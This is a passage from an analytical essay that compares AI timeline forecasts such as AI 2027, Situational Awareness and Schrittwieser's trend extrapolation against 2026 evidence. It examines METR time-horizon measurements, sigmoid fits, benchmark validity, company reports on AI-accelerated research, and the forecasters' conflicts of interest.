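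That last revision exposes a weakness in the method, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The time needed is then

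5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to May 2028. All the methods gave similar dates in the full model, but they share uncertain inputs. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move Kokotajlo's simple estimate to about May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

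The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Such a system is more advanced than an automated coder, and in August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic.

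### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

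Lifland and colleagues translate this result into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. Adding the result moved the model's median date for the superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

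The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be only about 1.3. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

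Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

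The two assessments could both be right, since they concern different companies. But the AI 2027 team moved its dates mainly because of evidence from one company, most of it unpublished. Google DeepMind's steady index is a reason to doubt that every leading developer has sped up as much.

### Situational Awareness against events

Aschenbrenner made fewer predictions that anyone can check by late 2026. He expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and they have far exceeded that on written tests. Todd puts the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 94% by September 2026.

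Aschenbrenner also estimated, using what he called a naive extrapolation, that a big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. He was nearly right about the size of the market, since OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July, but too early about any one company. Anthropic, the larger of the two, was earning about $65 billion a year in September.

Training runs may have grown more slowly than the roughly threefold a year that Aschenbrenner expected in Situational Awareness. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they stressed that they were very unsure. If they are right, models kept improving quickly even though single training runs did not grow as he expected.

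The central claim of Situational Awareness, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's whole job by 2027, still has a year left to come true. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and concluded that it was a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

### How other forecasters did

Schrittwieser claimed that extending straight lines on graphs would probably beat most experts' judgement. Todd's review of the previous 18 months largely supports him. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. He ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts.

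Most forecasters had expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so eight months earlier. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd had given only a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027. He attributes some of his errors to being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and the faster one continued.

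Extrapolating an exponential trend helped only with the right doubling time. Starting from GPT-5's revised time horizon of 214 minutes, doubling every seven months gives about 13 hours by September 2026, roughly a third of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

Todd was writing in October 2026, which probably makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. He could already count a forecast for the end of the year as too slow if AI had passed it, but he would have to wait until the year ended to count one as too fast. His clearest examples also come from mathematics, coding and revenue, where progress was especially quick. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point.

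## Which criticisms reach all three arguments, and which only one?

All three arguments are open to the criticisms that growth may level off and that test results may not carry over to real work. Objections to METR's time-horizon measure apply to Schrittwieser's essay and AI 2027's supporting forecast, but not to Situational Awareness, which was written before the measure existed. The best-known criticism of AI 2027's mathematics does not apply to the other two arguments.

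### Exponentials level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. Instead of an exponential they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off:

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the curve's steepness and timing. Growth starts to slow at the turning point, halfway to the ceiling. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Ge and colleagues offer this curve as a rival hypothesis and also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

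METR had also fitted a sigmoid and, as Ge and colleagues report, ruled out an early plateau because that fit put the turning point far in the future. The two fits probably disagree because they measure error differently. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons determine the curve's shape. METR works with logarithms, which give a twofold error the same weight at two seconds as at two hours, and on that scale the points showed no bend. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a much smaller error in minutes than METR's exponential, but they concede the comparison is unfair because METR never tried to minimise that error.

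Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote AI 2027, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released after the analysis landed above the fitted curve. The models on either side of the supposed turning point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours. METR's newer task suite accounts for some of the difference, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.55 still leaves more than twice the ceiling.

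Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for a base model's ability and one for its trained reasoning. It put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026 and predicted a plateau unless a new breakthrough arrived. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra does not fit that prediction either, unless such a breakthrough has occurred.

The failure of these curves doesn't prove that growth is exponential. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts. A sigmoid with a higher ceiling would still fit every point so far.

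Schrittwieser's example, Covid-19, levelled off too. Epidemics typically follow a sigmoid because the virus runs out of people to infect. Exponential extrapolation worked in early 2020 because that limit was still far away, and epidemiologists could estimate it. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus calls careless extrapolation the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the mistake of assuming that a baby who doubles its weight in four months will keep doubling at that rate until college. He is right about unlimited extrapolation, but Schrittwieser only needs the trend to last until the end of 2027.

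The Astral Codex Ten post recommends Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands, which means expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. In the simplest version, a trend that has run for T years has a chance of s / (T + s) of ending within the next s years. METR's trend was 6.6 years old when Schrittwieser wrote, so the chance of a break was about 10% before mid-2026 and 25% before the end of 2027. The growth in computing power that Aschenbrenner extrapolated had lasted about 15 years when he wrote, so the chance of a break by the end of 2027 was 19%. Lindy's law also counts against a sudden speed-up, so it doesn't support AI 2027's superexponential curve or the intelligence explosion that AI 2027 and Situational Awareness both expect.

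A forecast of a slowdown is more useful if it names a cause. Aschenbrenner names two, scarce data and the cost of ever larger clusters. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 revision, adds a third, that reinforcement learning could no longer expand so fast once it took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The post put growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. The rate reported in November 2026 was still about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

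### Is METR's measure sound?

In *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer, Witkin argues that the graph shows almost nothing of substance. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. About a third of the task families he could identify had public solutions, which models may have memorised. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its staff's professional network, timed only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards working slowly.

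METR disputes the last point. It paid bonuses for success and for beating everyone else's time, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR describes this scheme as pushing its estimates towards a lower bound. Witkin replies that only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so the average contractor still gained by going slowly.

The usual defence of the graph is that inflated human times would shift the whole line without changing its slope. Witkin answers that the errors are uneven. Specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, and correcting for that would lower the estimated growth rate.

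METR's horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 10.7 doublings in six years. If METR overstated the human time for hour-long tasks tenfold and for the shortest tasks not at all, the horizon would have doubled 7.4 times, about once every ten months instead of every seven. Some errors have the opposite effect. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which inflates the times for shorter tasks. Witkin's criticism therefore weakens the claim that an AI can do "eight-hour tasks" more than it weakens the claim of rapid growth.

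A more technical objection is that METR's method produces the straight line. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the line follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve to each model's results. A reply to that piece points out that many other curves give the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give a better answer in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which is that METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates the horizons, so the steady rise over time is a finding about the models.

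METR's graph ranks and spaces the models well, but Nguyen and Fithian found a fault in how it converts ability into human time. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But when they scored each model's ability without converting it to minutes, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling.

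That weakness matters most for AI 2027. The present tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should follow the same relationship. Jurkovic's 250 hours and Lifland's 20,000 are far beyond the measured range, while Schrittwieser's eight hours are within it.

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with such systems. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, then on METR's curve the 99% horizon is about 100 to 380 times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of between 6 and 24 minutes. Raising that to 40 hours would take another 6.6 to 8.6 doublings, or two to two and a half years at the recent pace. These figures are rough, since the curve is least certain at its ends, but they show that a forecast can be right about when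 models will complete a day's work with 50% success and still be years early for work that nobody checks.

Schrittwieser's other measurement, GDPval, has a different flaw, which is that its scores can't exceed 100%. Converting the scores to odds removes this ceiling, but the trend then depends on which scale is used. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the win rate rose by 26.5 points, while the odds rose from 0.14 to 0.64, doubling about every seven months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that neither description is the correct one, because a claim about the speed of progress requires a scale on which each step is the same improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, and no such scale exists for AI capability. GDPval can show that models have caught up with experts on its tasks, which is enough for Schrittwieser's second prediction, but it can't show an exponential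 trend across industries.

### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

Companies now publish some results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks its researchers delegate to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also varied by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports a 75% failure rate on complex inference code, which is used to run trained models.

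Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two groups of tasks gives rough time horizons for this work. The calculation below uses the geometric midpoint of each group's task lengths, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Finished, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

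If Schrittwieser's first prediction was about real assignments, it had failed even at a 50% success rate. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace he assumed. The 80% horizon hardly changed, though that estimate is less certain because it is much shorter than any task in the data.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons at the 80% level and compares these with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and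 9 minutes at Google.

The comparison assumes that the index converts reliably into hours and that an hour means the same thing in both sets of data. The second assumption is doubtful because METR times newcomers to a project, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI and Google count the hours of their own experienced staff, that difference alone could reduce the ratios of 33 and 41 to between about two and eight.

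Naam addresses critics' objections that the index may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he examined, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a great deal when the threshold is 80% success. If 15% of delegated tasks cannot be completed, perhaps because the agent lacks access to something, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that by August Claude was leading 26% of the work of developing the company's models, up from less than 1% six months earlier. That figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and includes work under human supervision, so it doesn't answer Naam directly.

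Real work is messier than the tests, which counts against all three arguments, but not equally. Schrittwieser makes no allowance for it. Aschenbrenner expects unhobbling to remove most of the problem by 2027. Lifland allowed for it in AI 2027's forecast by requiring a horizon on METR's tasks 20 times as long as the one he thought sufficient on real work. Dividing Naam's ratio of 111 by 20 leaves a gap of a factor of between five and six.

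### Objections to one forecast's mathematics

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly criticized the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. The forecast therefore barely depends on current ability, and measurements of that ability give it little support. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed 15-second tasks at 80% success instead of 15-minute ones, the curve would reach Jurkovic's 250 hours only about seven months later. With fixed doublings of 4.5 months, the delay would be more than two years.

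The critic also objected that the curve fitted past AI progress badly. Extended backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it puts GPT-2's level of ability nearly eight years earlier, but GPT-2 actually came out six years earlier. Another complaint was that the published graph didn't match the model behind it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They have since acknowledged the error in the graph and replaced the model. Their best argument for some kind of superexponential growth is that an AI as capable as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives this some support. It measures the longest tasks on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's human contractors, and finds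 that this length doubles every 1.9 months. Neither the argument nor this finding justifies the specific 10% figure or shows when the acceleration should begin.

This critique does not apply to Schrittwieser, whose doublings all take the same time. His first prediction is also too near-term for the choice of curve to matter. Eight hours is 1.8 doublings from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes, and making each doubling 10% shorter than the last would bring the date forward by about two weeks. The critique also does not apply to Aschenbrenner's count, because he assumes steady growth until AGI.

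AI 2027 and Situational Awareness both argue that automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in nearly every field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that it need not, because progress in other fields may depend on data that takes time to collect. This criticism doesn't apply to Schrittwieser's post, which doesn't make that argument. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic concerns AI research, so it doesn't show whether other fields would advance as quickly.

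Lewis's argument about scales exposes a weakness specific to Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in computing power is a definite quantity, but the step from preschooler to high-school student is not, so five more orders of magnitude may not produce as large an improvement as the previous five. METR at least ties its scale to tasks that people perform, whereas Aschenbrenner ties his to an analogy. His forecast of the inputs could therefore be right and his date for AGI still be wrong.

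### The forecasters' interests

Schrittwieser works for Anthropic, which benefits when customers and investors expect rapid progress, and its model came first in the GDPval results he cited. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI around the time he published his essays. Kokotajlo, by contrast, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares by refusing. His reputation now depends partly on AI 2027, just as Marcus's depends partly on scepticism.

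Some sources are also less independent than they appear. Jurkovic co-wrote both METR's original study and AI 2027's supporting forecast. Cotra, whose account of Opus 4.6 supports the faster trend, works at METR.

These interests matter little where outsiders can repeat the work. METR publishes its task results, and Ge and colleagues reanalysed them without its approval, as did Nguyen and Fithian. The interests matter more where a forecaster relies on judgement, as Schrittwieser does when he attributes GPT-5's flatter GDPval result to its consumer focus, or Aschenbrenner when he chooses a tenfold speed-up. They matter most for the evidence from inside Anthropic, because the company decided which parts to make public.
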